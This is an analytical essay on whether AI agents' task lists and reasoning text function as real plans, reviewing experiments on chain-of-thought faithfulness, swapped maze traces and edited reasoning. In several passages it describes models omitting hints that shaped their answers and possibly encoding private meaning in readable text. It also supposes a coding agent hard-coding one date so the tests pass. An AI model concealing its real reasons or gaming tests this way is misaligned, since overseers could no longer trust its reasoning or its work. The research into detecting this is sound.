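Sheffield and colleagues want a developer to be able to apply their permissive standard before training begins, knowing only the design and the training method. They accept that it will miss some changes in how readable the text is. The stricter standard is more useful for deciding whether a particular plan means what it seems to mean, because a list that reinforcement learning had turned into private shorthand would still pass the permissive one. The third exclusion matters for both standards, because text trained to encode activations might look like sensible English while the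 model used it as a code.

When training leaves it uncertain whether a model uses only the ordinary meaning of its written plan, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the text with a paraphrase. If the model does use only that meaning, "run the test suite again" should work as well as "rerun the tests". If performance drops, the model may have been relying on something a human reader would miss. Unfamiliar wording can also lower performance by itself, so they describe a version of the test that first trains the model lightly on both the original and paraphrased text.

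The argument should also apply to task lists and memory files, since the same model writes and reads them. But it covers only what the text means. Even if "change the code" has its ordinary meaning, the model may have chosen that step for reasons it never wrote down, and it may not carry it out.

### Four formats against the five tests

The task list in Codex is advisory. It would be enforced if the scaffold gave the model one step of the date-parser repair at a time and moved to the next only after a check had passed. The table applies the five tests for explicit representation to advisory lists, enforced lists, reasoning text and a memory file.

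| Test | Reasoning text | Advisory task list | Enforced task list | Memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored item | Yes, while it stays in the context | Yes, the scaffold keeps it | Yes, the scaffold keeps it | Yes, and it outlasts the run |
| Actions, order and goal | Varies: the steps may be mixed with rejected ideas | Mostly: the goal is often only in the user's request | Mostly: steps and order are definite, but the goal may be elsewhere | Varies: a full plan file has all three, four short lines don't |
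| Availability | Yes, the model receives it at every forward pass | Yes, once the list is in the context | Yes, the code can look up the next step | Yes, once the scaffold loads it or the model opens it |
| Consumer | Unproven: the model receives the text but may not act on it | Unproven, for the same reason | Yes, the code selects each step from the list | Unproven: a later run may read the file and ignore it |
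| Error | Possible, but the model may notice the mistake | Possible, but the model may notice the mistake | Yes for order and omissions: the code skips a missing step | Possible, and more likely if the new run can't check the facts |

The enforced list comes closest to the classical case because the scaffold's code, like PLANEX, reads the plan and picks the next step from it. If someone deleted "reproduce the failure" from the list, the model would never receive that instruction. For the other formats, we need evidence about the model's behaviour before we can say that the plan has a consumer.

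Even so, the enforced list differs from the robot's plan. Each step that PLANEX read was an action the robot could perform, but a step like "Change the code" leaves most of the work to the model. Both the enforcing code and the model therefore use the list, the code to determine which step comes next and the model to work out what that step involves.

Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, leaves less for the model to interpret. Buckner describes how Voyager translates plans in English into program code and keeps the programs that work, so that it can combine them in later plans. But the program controls the character. If the English plan called for five pieces of coal and the program stopped at four, Voyager would mine four. The English plan would be explicit for the model that translated it, but the game would not use it.

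### A stock routine from the training data

Anyone who has read a few programming guides could write the four steps without looking at the date parser. The model might have done the same by reproducing a routine that appears thousands of times in its training data, so it may seem odd to call the plan the agent's own.

But an agent can use a plan that it didn't come up with. Belief-desire-intention programs, for example, usually execute plans that a programmer wrote. How the agent adapts the routine to the case is better evidence of whether it is using the plan. If the project has no tests, an agent that is using the four steps has to write one or find another way to check the repair. An agent that writes the same four lines for every request, including a request to translate a letter, probably isn't using them.

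Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, answer a broader version of this objection, that language models only memorise and therefore represent nothing. They reply that a model can both memorise and represent if representing just means carrying information, though memorising could be a problem if representing requires flexible reasoning. They also give evidence that models generalise. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. Researchers trained a model on games that began with three of them, and it played equally well in games that began with the fourth. This shows that a network can learn more than a stock of examples, but a particular task list might still be copied from one.

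### A plan the model has not adopted

A model can also write a plan without adopting it, as in Carlsmith's example of the business plan. If *Language Models as Agent Models* is right, the intentions that shape the text may belong to whatever author the model infers, who could be a character in a story. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that agents inherit the unpredictability of the language models inside them, and that we shouldn't assume agents can sustain coherent goals.

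Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful but undecided. They observe that coding agents often write a bullet-point plan and then follow it, which makes it natural to call the current plan an intention. But they list several reasons for doubt: users set the goals, each session starts from a blank slate, and the different kinds of training and instruction that shape an agent don't form a clear hierarchy of goals. They think the most serious problem may be that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One of their suggestions is that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires.

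Some of these doubts don't count against adopting a plan. An architect who works to a client's brief still has a plan for the house, so it shouldn't matter that the user chose the goal. An hour-long session is long enough for an hour-long plan, and memory files can carry a plan beyond the session. Instability is a better objection. If an agent drops its plan because the user rewords the request, it probably never adopted the plan in Bratman's sense.

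His account suggests what to look for in the agent's later conduct:

- **Settled questions.** Having decided against replacing the date parser with a standard library, the agent doesn't reconsider at every step, but it does if the repair fails.
- **Means.** It finds or installs whatever it needs to run the tests before it reaches the step that requires them.
- **Conflicts.** It rejects a shortcut that would make a later step impossible, such as deleting the failing test.
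- **Interruptions.** If the user asks an unrelated question after step two, it answers and then goes on to step three.

A competent agent might do any of these things without a written plan, because the task calls for them. The evidence is better when the agent follows something in the list that the task doesn't require. Suppose the agent has to correct two files and either could come first. If it keeps to the order on its list in run after run, and reverses the order when someone reverses the list, it is using the list. A ticked item is much weaker evidence, because marking "rerun the tests" as completed only changes the text of the list. We still have to check whether the agent ran them.

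## The case that the text is working state or commentary, not a plan

An agent could write its four steps and repair the date parser without having used the steps as a plan. Writing them may have helped the model for reasons that have little to do with what they mean to a reader. The text would then be working state, which the model needs in order to continue. Or the model may already have settled on the repair, in which case the text is a commentary on that choice. Sceptics often make both claims together, but the claims conflict, because working state affects what the model does next and pure commentary does not.

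### Ten seconds at a whiteboard

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, imagine someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results, leave out most of the thinking behind them, and perhaps use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else. An observer who read the board as ordinary English could easily misunderstand it.

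A language model works under a similar constraint, which Levy and colleagues write as a recursion. If $S_0$ is the user's input and $M$ is the model, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means adding to the end. Each forward pass adds one token, $M(S_k)$, to the text so far, $S_k$, and only the text carries information to the next pass. Since a single pass can do a limited amount of work, a model that writes down a result and reads it again can solve problems that are too long for one pass.

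Levy and colleagues therefore regard the text as state in the computer scientist's sense, the stored information that a process needs to continue. They use the Catalan numbers to show how little such information may reveal. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, a program multiplies the list so far by its reverse, term by term, and adds the products. From the first five numbers it gets 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

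The program needs those five numbers to reach 42, but they don't explain how it got there, because they leave out the multiplications. A program might also leave out some of the results, for example by working out two numbers at each step and writing down only the second.

Now suppose the program adds 10 to every number before storing it and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one. Its list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it subtracts 10 from the last entry to report 42. The result is still correct, but a reader who takes the 24 at face value is wrong, because it stands for 14. Levy and colleagues suggest that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the phrase might also be a code for something else.

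### State that is also a plan

The Catalan example shows that a process could use text in this way, but Levy and colleagues leave open whether language models do. They grant that training on ordinary language may favour ordinary meanings, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues also argue, partly because a private code would take extra computation.

But even the disguised list is an explicit representation, because it is stored, and the program recovers its content with one subtraction and acts on it. If someone changed the 24 to 25, the error would carry over, and the program would read 15 instead of 14 and report 44. The list's consumer is the program, not the human reader. If a model wrote its plans in a private code, it would still have plans, even though people couldn't read them.

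The Catalan list isn't a plan, for the simpler reason that it contains no actions. It holds results, and the rule for what to do next is in the program. PLANEX's list was also state, since the robot could not have continued without it, but it named actions in order and PLANEX used it to choose among them. The date-parser file contains both results and actions. The two ticks are results, while "change the code" and "rerun the tests" are actions the agent has yet to take. Levy and colleagues describe state as forward-looking, unlike a log of what has already happened, so calling the text state leaves open whether it is also a plan. That depends on whether the model uses the last two lines as things to do.

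The whiteboard comparison also fits an agent less well than it fits a model answering a question. The failing test that the first run wrote is still in the folder, so a second run could look at the test, see that the parser still needs repair, and change the code without reading the list.

### Mazes with the wrong working

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) give the most striking evidence that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. They trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The model receives the positions of the start, the goal and the walls. It first writes a trace, which is a record of a search for the path, and then produces the moves from start to goal.

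The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each cell a score, the distance travelled to reach it plus an estimate of the distance left, and explores the cell with the lowest score first. The trace lists every cell A* adds to its queue or finishes with. Because A* follows exact rules, a program can check each line of a trace, which isn't possible for pages of reasoning in English.

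The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and each trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One group trained on only mazes and solutions. The second group's data also included a correct trace, the record of a search through the maze, before each solution. The third group's data had "swapped" traces instead, each recording a search through a different maze. The training solutions were correct for all three groups.

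On mazes of the kind used in training, a model trained on correct traces found a valid path 79.9 per cent of the time. The model trained on swapped traces did so 83.3 per cent of the time, though none of its traces was valid for the maze it was solving. The model trained only on solutions did so 10 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the proportion swapped approached 100 per cent. They conclude that the traces have to be consistent rather than correct.

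Even the models trained only on correct traces didn't always need to write a valid one to find a correct path. On mazes harder than those in training, 51.8 per cent of the correct paths came after a valid trace.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model already trained on ordinary text, and wrote the traces in English sentences. They describe the results as preliminary and largely consistent with those of the small models. The table gives the percentage of valid paths for models trained on one kind of loop-free maze and tested on that kind and two others.

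| Model | Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Same kind as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small model | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Small model | Open caves with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same kind as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Open caves with loops | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

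The Qwen3-8B results seem to conflict with this. Swapped traces gave the model no advantage over solutions alone on four of the five kinds of maze tested, and correct traces beat swapped ones on all five. On the mazes with long corridors, correct traces raised accuracy by about 21 points, while swapped ones lowered it slightly. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen3-8B's earlier training may have included maze problems, which would explain why it did so well with solutions alone. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a model that has learned English benefits as much from irrelevant text as from relevant text.

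### From small maze models to agents

The small-model results may not apply to a coding agent. The tokens meant nothing to these models before training, and training then taught the swapped group that a trace has no connection with its maze. A model trained on programmers' writing has already seen a great deal of evidence that "rerun the tests" has to do with tests. The small models were also very narrow. Valmeekam and colleagues gave the model trained on correct traces 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, and it solved five. A* finds such paths almost immediately, so even this model had apparently picked up the style of the algorithm without learning to search.

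The swap also left the plans unchanged. In the maze task, the plan is the sequence of moves, and the trace is the working that comes before it. Every group trained on correct moves. If the researchers had paired each maze with another maze's moves, the paths would have run into walls. The agent's four lines are more like the moves than the working, since they list actions in order. They differ from the moves in that the model has to reread them and can ignore them, whereas the program that checks the maze simply follows the path.

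Some of the evidence comes from larger models. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which members of their group trained existing Llama and Qwen models to answer questions in steps. The models trained on incorrect steps did better than those trained on correct ones. Evidently, a model that has already learned English does not necessarily depend on the content of its intermediate steps.

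Another of the maze results may matter more for agents, because developers often train models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct result and ignores the text before it. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models this way. One model that had learned from correct traces went from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent valid paths on its own kind of maze, but the share of those paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. In a second model, trained on other mazes, the share stayed at 97 or 98 per cent. Training for results can therefore weaken the connection between the text and the answer, but it doesn't always.

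Kambhampati and colleagues advise researchers to stop looking for human meaning in these traces, and users to trust a solution only if something has checked it. They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, a useful addition $A$ is any string that makes a correct solution more likely:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct} \mid T)$$

This condition does not require $A$ to be readable. However, their position is more moderate than their title suggests. They accept that a trace can have a meaning people can follow, and claim only that it doesn't have to.

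They also exempt tool calls, which they call commitments to the outside world. A request to delete a file has to be in a form the software can execute, and the agent may be unable to undo the deletion. An agent's task list is harder to classify. The model updates it with a tool call, so the update is a commitment in form, but the "update_plan" tool in Codex would accept any sentences in the right format, and the call doesn't oblige the agent to do anything.

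If agents repair more programs when they write a list first, that alone is not evidence that they use the list's contents. In the maze experiments, the small models improved enormously after writing traces about the wrong maze.

### Hints that models don't mention

The claim that the text is commentary rests on different experiments, in which researchers change a model's answer and then check whether its written reasoning mentions the cause. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding misleading features to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention it.

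In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to Young. The models tended to write longer reasoning when they left out the hint than when they acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

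Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. One kind of hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, and another was that the model itself had chosen C in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested option, which happened 10,276 times.

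The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. Models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer least often, at 35.5 per cent, and an answer key obtained without permission most often, at 79.4 per cent.

These rates cannot be reliably compared with the earlier, much lower ones. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of influential hints in Young's experiment and 39 per cent in Chen's. Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints and partly to a broader definition of acknowledgement, and adds that the model may have changed between the two tests. The rates also depend on the judging method, since a second procedure applied to the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6 per cent overall instead of 69.7.

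Whether an acknowledgement is found depends even more on where one looks. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint, and in 11.8 per cent of them no acknowledgement appeared in either the reasoning or the answer.

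An agent gets most of its information from files and tool results, not from remarks in a question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies how a model learns about a user's preference. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives signs of the user's politics. These appear in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

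Gema and colleagues looked only at answers that followed the preference and counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. All 15 open-weight models tested recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and tools by at most 0.07.

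The absolute rates again depend on the judge. GPT-5.6-Luna, the second judge, gave higher rates for every model, but the main pattern was the same. The researchers also wrote the tool call themselves, so the models were continuing from the result of a call they had not made. The experiments by Young and by Gema and colleagues both used open-weight models, so they don't directly measure the closed models that usually run in Claude Code and Codex.

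### A false reason with a usable plan

A model's failure to mention a hint doesn't show that its reasoning is commentary on a choice already made. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes several ways a hint might act. It might tilt the reasoning a little at each sentence until the text leads to the suggested answer, or it might have its effect at one point, early or late. If the bias builds up sentence by sentence, the text helps to cause the answer even though it leaves out the hint. The rate at which models mention hints is the same either way. Gema and colleagues similarly note that their measure records whether the reasoning reports a decision, not whether the reasoning produced the answer. Researchers can study whether it did by editing a model's reasoning partway through, and *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combines such edits with a check on whether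 the model admits their influence.

Even if the text is wrong about how the model made a choice, it could still guide what the model does afterwards. Suppose a man chooses Lisbon for a holiday because of an advertisement he has half forgotten, but tells his friends he is going for the architecture. He then writes an itinerary with a museum on Monday and a train to Sintra on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he takes the train. His explanation of the choice is wrong, but it would be odd to conclude that the itinerary isn't his plan, because that depends on whether it fits what he goes on to do, not on why he chose Lisbon.

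The hint experiments test only explanations of this kind. A multiple-choice question ends when the model gives a letter, so there are no later steps for the text to guide. An agent's text can leave out something that influenced a decision and still guide later steps. Suppose the folder with the date parser contains a note in which the lead programmer complains about adding new libraries. The agent reads the note, decides to patch the parser instead of replacing it with a standard library, and writes that a patch is quicker. The note influenced the decision, but the written reasoning doesn't mention it. The agent may still work through its four steps because they are on the list.

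This reply has limits, because the note stays in the context after the agent has made its choice and can affect every later step. If the patch proves slow and difficult, someone who believed the stated reason would expect the agent to switch to the library, but the agent may keep patching because of the note. An unfaithful explanation of a good plan can therefore mislead people about what the agent will do when the plan runs into trouble. In the experiment by Gema and colleagues, models were least likely to record the influence of information that they had to infer from raw material in a tool result, which is how the agent came across the note.

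Unmentioned influences are more damaging when they concern the goal, because the goal is part of a plan's content. Chen and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning in a setting where exploiting hints earned rewards. Young reports that the models learned to use the hints and mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. A coding agent trained in a similar way might write that it will repair the parser while choosing whatever will pass the tests. It could then add code that gives the right answer for "03/04/2026" and leaves every other date wrong. An agent that repaired the parser properly could follow the same four lines in the same order, and the two would differ only in the code they wrote at step three.

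## Whether changing the reasoning text changes the action

Suppose the date-parser agent writes, "The format string has the day and month reversed, so I'll swap them," and then swaps them. The text and the action match, but the model might have selected the swap while reading the code, and that choice could have produced both the sentence and the edit.

We can test whether the sentence affects the agent's action by changing it and leaving the rest of the context alone. Watching the agent isn't enough, because its behavior looks the same from outside either way. If we rewrite the sentence to give the computer's regional settings as the cause, and the agent then opens those settings, the text is affecting what it does. If the agent still swaps the day and the month, the text may have had no effect, or the agent may have noticed that the new sentence was wrong.

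Finding matching features inside the network doesn't show that they affect the answer either. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models use many of the same internal features when they answer directly and when they answer after reasoning. But when the overlap was high, suppressing the shared features was only 8 per cent more likely than usual to have a large effect on the answer.

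### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests that many later experiments build on. The 175-billion-parameter model it studied wrote about four sentences of reasoning before answering each multiple-choice question, and the questions came from eight collections.

The researchers deleted the end of the reasoning and asked the model to answer immediately. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, removing the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent on three sets of school science questions. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the deleted text to reach it. If the answer changes, the deleted text mattered, but it could have mattered either because of its content or because writing it gave the model room for more computation.

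**Inserting a mistake.** In one AQuA problem, 30 per cent of an invented people own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 per cent of the whole population own at least four. The researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning and let the model continue. It arrived at 6 per cent, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67. This design can show that an error in the text leads to an error in the answer, which is the fifth test for explicit representation. If the answer doesn't change, the design can't show whether the model ignored the text or corrected the error.

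Giving the model rows of dots in place of its reasoning did not raise its accuracy on any task, even when there were as many dots as there had been words. The extra computation therefore can't explain the benefit of reasoning for this model, which had not been trained to use dots.

When a second model paraphrased the reasoning without seeing the question, accuracy hardly changed. This is evidence against the model encoding hidden information in its wording, but it doesn't show that the model used the meaning, because a model that ignored its reasoning would do just as well with a paraphrase. The result is informative about whether the model used the meaning only alongside a test in which changing the meaning changes the answer.

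How much the model depended on its reasoning text poorly predicted how much the reasoning improved its accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning improved accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model's answers depended on the text more than they did on any other set except AQuA. Dependence also varied with model size. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems of varying difficulty, larger models depended less on the text, and so did models given easier sums. A model that can do a task in its activations has less need for written reasoning, so a result from one model and task may not hold for another.

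All of these tests start from the reasoning that the model wrote for the question it is answering. A later design instead inserts reasoning that the model wrote for a different decision. The inserted text is fluent but leads to a different action, so researchers can see which of the two actions the model takes.

### Transplanted reasoning in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this design with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent moves left, right, up or down each turn on a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text characters. It has to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. Each turn it sees the whole grid and knows whether it has the key, but it has no record of earlier moves. Its reasoning is therefore about a single move, though the median length is 1,480 tokens.

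For the transplant, the researchers took the prompt from one decision and added the first 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the reasoning from another decision, in which the model had made a different move. They then added a fixed ending that forced an answer, and measured the probability of each move. Across 396 mismatched pairs, the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning had a mean probability between 0.598 and 0.673, depending on how much of the reasoning they added. The move from the decision that supplied the prompt had a mean probability between 0.129 and 0.165.

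In 396 controls, the prompt and the reasoning came from the same decision. With 90 per cent of the reasoning in place, the model's top choice matched the move the reasoning led to in 98.5 per cent of controls and in 68.9 per cent of mismatched pairs, even though the true grid was still in the context. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8 per cent of cases.

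The transplant changes more than a plan, however. Early in a decision, the model mostly describes the grid, so the borrowed text may have given it the wrong position. It might then have worked out the wrong move itself. In undisturbed runs, the model gave its eventual move a mean probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of its reasoning, yet the shortest transplant, also a first tenth, gave the borrowed move a probability of about 0.6. Okcu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

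A smaller edit avoids the first problem. At 240 points in the model's reasoning, the researchers added one sentence in which the model appeared to check the grid again and conclude that its second choice was the correct move. In the analysis they kept the 201 cases where this wasn't the move the model went on to make. How often the sentence worked depended on how likely the model had been to make its eventual move:

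| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Cases in which the model switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 and above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form, which named no move, changed the model's choice in 9.6 per cent of cases. A sentence that supported the current choice raised that choice's mean probability from 0.757 to 0.989. So the effect came mainly from the content of the added sentence. But the sentence gave the model an answer, and the model had to choose immediately, with no chance to look at the grid again and disagree.

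### Edits to the activations

The researchers also tried to change the move without changing the reasoning text. They edited the activations at about the last 12 reasoning tokens, from which they could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing all the activations at those tokens, at the best layer they tried, produced the intended move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

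Text can only affect the model's next move through its activations, so the results don't show that the text matters and the activations don't. The comparison also favours the text, because editing the activations of a dozen tokens at one layer leaves hundreds of earlier tokens in the context that the model can still use. Okcu and colleagues say only that the edits they tested gave little control over the action, and they had no edit known to work on this model for comparison.

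They also looked at whether reasoning helps because it gives the model a clearer idea of where it is, and found little sign of this. They trained small classifiers to read the agent's position from the network's activations. Before reasoning, the classifiers identified the exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time, and after reasoning only 13.1 per cent. Yet the moves fitted the model's apparent knowledge better. To measure the fit, they estimated how much the model values each state, $g(s)$, from the moves it makes. If $\hat q$ is the set of probabilities that the classifiers give to the possible states, and $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows from move $a$ in state $s$, the belief-action gap is

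$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

The gap is the value the model loses by making move $a$ instead of the best move, given what it seems to believe. Reasoning reduced the mean gap from 0.467 to 0.268. The estimate of what the model values is rough. It predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. More direct evidence comes from asking the model six questions about the grid at points during its reasoning. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, and any of its answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases.

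### A preference that settles halfway through

The same study contains a result that seems to support the opposite view. By forcing an answer at up to 80 points in each decision, the researchers could follow the model's preferred move, $\hat a_k$, as the reasoning grew. They defined commitment as the first point after which the preference never changed again:

$$k^{\text{com}} = \min\{k : \hat a_{k'} = \hat a_k \ \text{for all } k' \ge k\}$$

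Over 1,276 decisions, the model's preference settled at a median of 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. In 753 of them, the researchers could find a sentence in which the model committed to the move in writing. The preference had settled before that sentence in 99.87 per cent of these cases, by a median of 523 tokens. Much of the text that appears to be making the decision therefore seems to come after it.

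Both results can hold because the model's preference at the halfway point already depends on the first half of the text. With only the prompt, the model gave its eventual move a mean probability of 0.34, not much above the 0.25 of a random guess. This rose to 0.92 by the last quarter of the reasoning. The prompt and the network stayed the same, so the rise must come from the added text, either through its content or through the extra computation it allows. The probability rose almost as much in stretches where the model had not yet mentioned a candidate move, so the text can shape a preference before it names a move.

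A settled preference can also change. Commitment describes what happened in an undisturbed run. A driver who has decided to turn left will turn right if a passenger says the road on the left is closed. Similarly, the model usually switched moves after one contrary sentence, even when it had assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to the move it would otherwise have made.

The figure of 99.87 per cent is high partly because of how the researchers define a written commitment. A sentence counts only if it states a conclusion and no later sentence mentions a different move. If the model says it has decided to go up and then briefly reconsiders going left, the earlier statement doesn't count. Under a looser measure, which uses the first mention of any candidate move, the preference settled before the text in only 37 per cent of decisions.

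On this evidence, the first half of the reasoning helps produce the move, and much of the second half is checking or commentary. Cutting off the second half would usually leave the move unchanged, but an error in that half, whether made by the model or inserted by someone, could still change it.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports signs of a decision even earlier. On two sets of tool-use problems, a model's activations before it wrote any reasoning strongly predicted whether it would call a tool. Whether to use a tool is a yes-or-no question, and the user's request often makes the answer obvious, so the reasoning may matter less than it does in a grid. Early signals also don't always lead to the matching action. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a simple classifier can detect from the activations whether a tool is needed, even when the agent fails to act accordingly.

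### Moving locked files

A grid move is a simple action, and the model does not retain it. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, as agents on a task closer to office work. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive and never touch a locked one. Occasionally, a background job changes the lock on a file and announces which file it changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent can work this out from the history in its context.

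Qwen3-8B broke the rule in between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file when it reasoned before each command, and in 22.8 per cent when it did not. To find out why, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved situations for each model and varied the text just before the command. The table gives the percentage of attempts aimed at a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
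|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| As many dots as the model's own reasoning has tokens | 46.6 | 39.6 |
| Reasoning the model wrote in another episode | 82.1 | 40.0 |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 31.7 | 15.6 |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Dots made almost no difference. Fluent reasoning about the wrong situation was no better than no reasoning, though it did help the small maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues, which had been trained on mismatched traces.

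A model given the accurate table could identify the locked files almost perfectly, yet it often moved a locked file anyway. It also attempted many more moves, so the number of violations per situation did not fall. The model's own reasoning evidently supplied something beyond the facts in the table, such as a conclusion about what to do next.

The researchers then built pairs of histories that were identical except that one file started out locked in one and unlocked in the other. They had the model reason about each history separately, then swapped the reasoning. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it kept the reasoning it had written for the locked history, but moved it in 43 when given the reasoning from the unlocked history. That same reasoning led it to move the file in 45 pairs when the file was unlocked, so the actual state of the lock made hardly any difference,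 even though it was in the context the whole time. With the reasoning from the unlocked history, Qwen3.5-9B moved the file in 41 of 104 pairs whether the file was locked or unlocked.

In a further test, Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences that said whether the file was locked and left the rest of the reasoning in place. This changed the command in just one pair. If the text said the file was locked but still concluded that the agent should move it, the agent generally moved it. They infer that the command follows the conclusions and plan in the text. This is the best evidence so far that the part of the reasoning that says what to do has its own effect on the command.

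When the lock had changed since the start, swapping the reasoning had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B's actions because the swapped-in reasoning seldom recommended moving the file. The swap raised Qwen3-8B's moves of the locked file from 4 to 39 in 122 pairs, but Qwen3.5-9B's only from 7 to 12 in 303. Qwen3.5-9B also moved the file only 12 times when the same reasoning was used in the history it was written for.

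Reasoning from earlier turns mattered less. Removing it made no clear difference to Qwen3-8B in short episodes, as long as the model reasoned afresh each time. In episodes twice as long, keeping it cut violations from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent. Old text could also mislead the model. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, but the file later became locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of these cases when the note was in its context and in 10 when it was not.

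Both models are small and come from one developer, and the swaps test one command at a time. Still, the agent acts on its text in a setting where anyone can check the right action against the record.

### When the answer stays the same

Khanzadeh (2026) reports much weaker effects in *Project Ariadne*. An agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics. A second model rewrote the first step of the agent's reasoning to contradict the original, and the agent continued from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored how similar the new answer was to the old one, from 0 to 1. Khanzadeh counted a violation when the contradiction was substantial but the answers were nearly the same.

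The violation rate was 92 per cent for general knowledge, 96 per cent for science and 20 per cent for mathematics. One step was rewritten as a denial that humans cause global warming, but the agent's final answer was almost identical to the original. Khanzadeh concludes that for factual questions the reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and that the answer comes from the model's existing knowledge.

Khanzadeh's figures should be read with some caution. He describes a dataset of 500 questions but later gives an overall rate of 76.7 per cent for 30 reasoning texts. The three separate rates can't come from those 30, because even with rounding, those rates would require at least 40 texts. He also doesn't report a control in which the first step was reworded without changing its meaning.

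His explanation also has a gap. He observes that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and went back to its original view. If it wrote the correction down, the final answer may have depended on the corrected text, so we can't tell from the disappearance of an early error whether the agent used the later steps. A person who writes "turn left at the church", crosses it out and writes "turn right" is still following the directions when they turn right.

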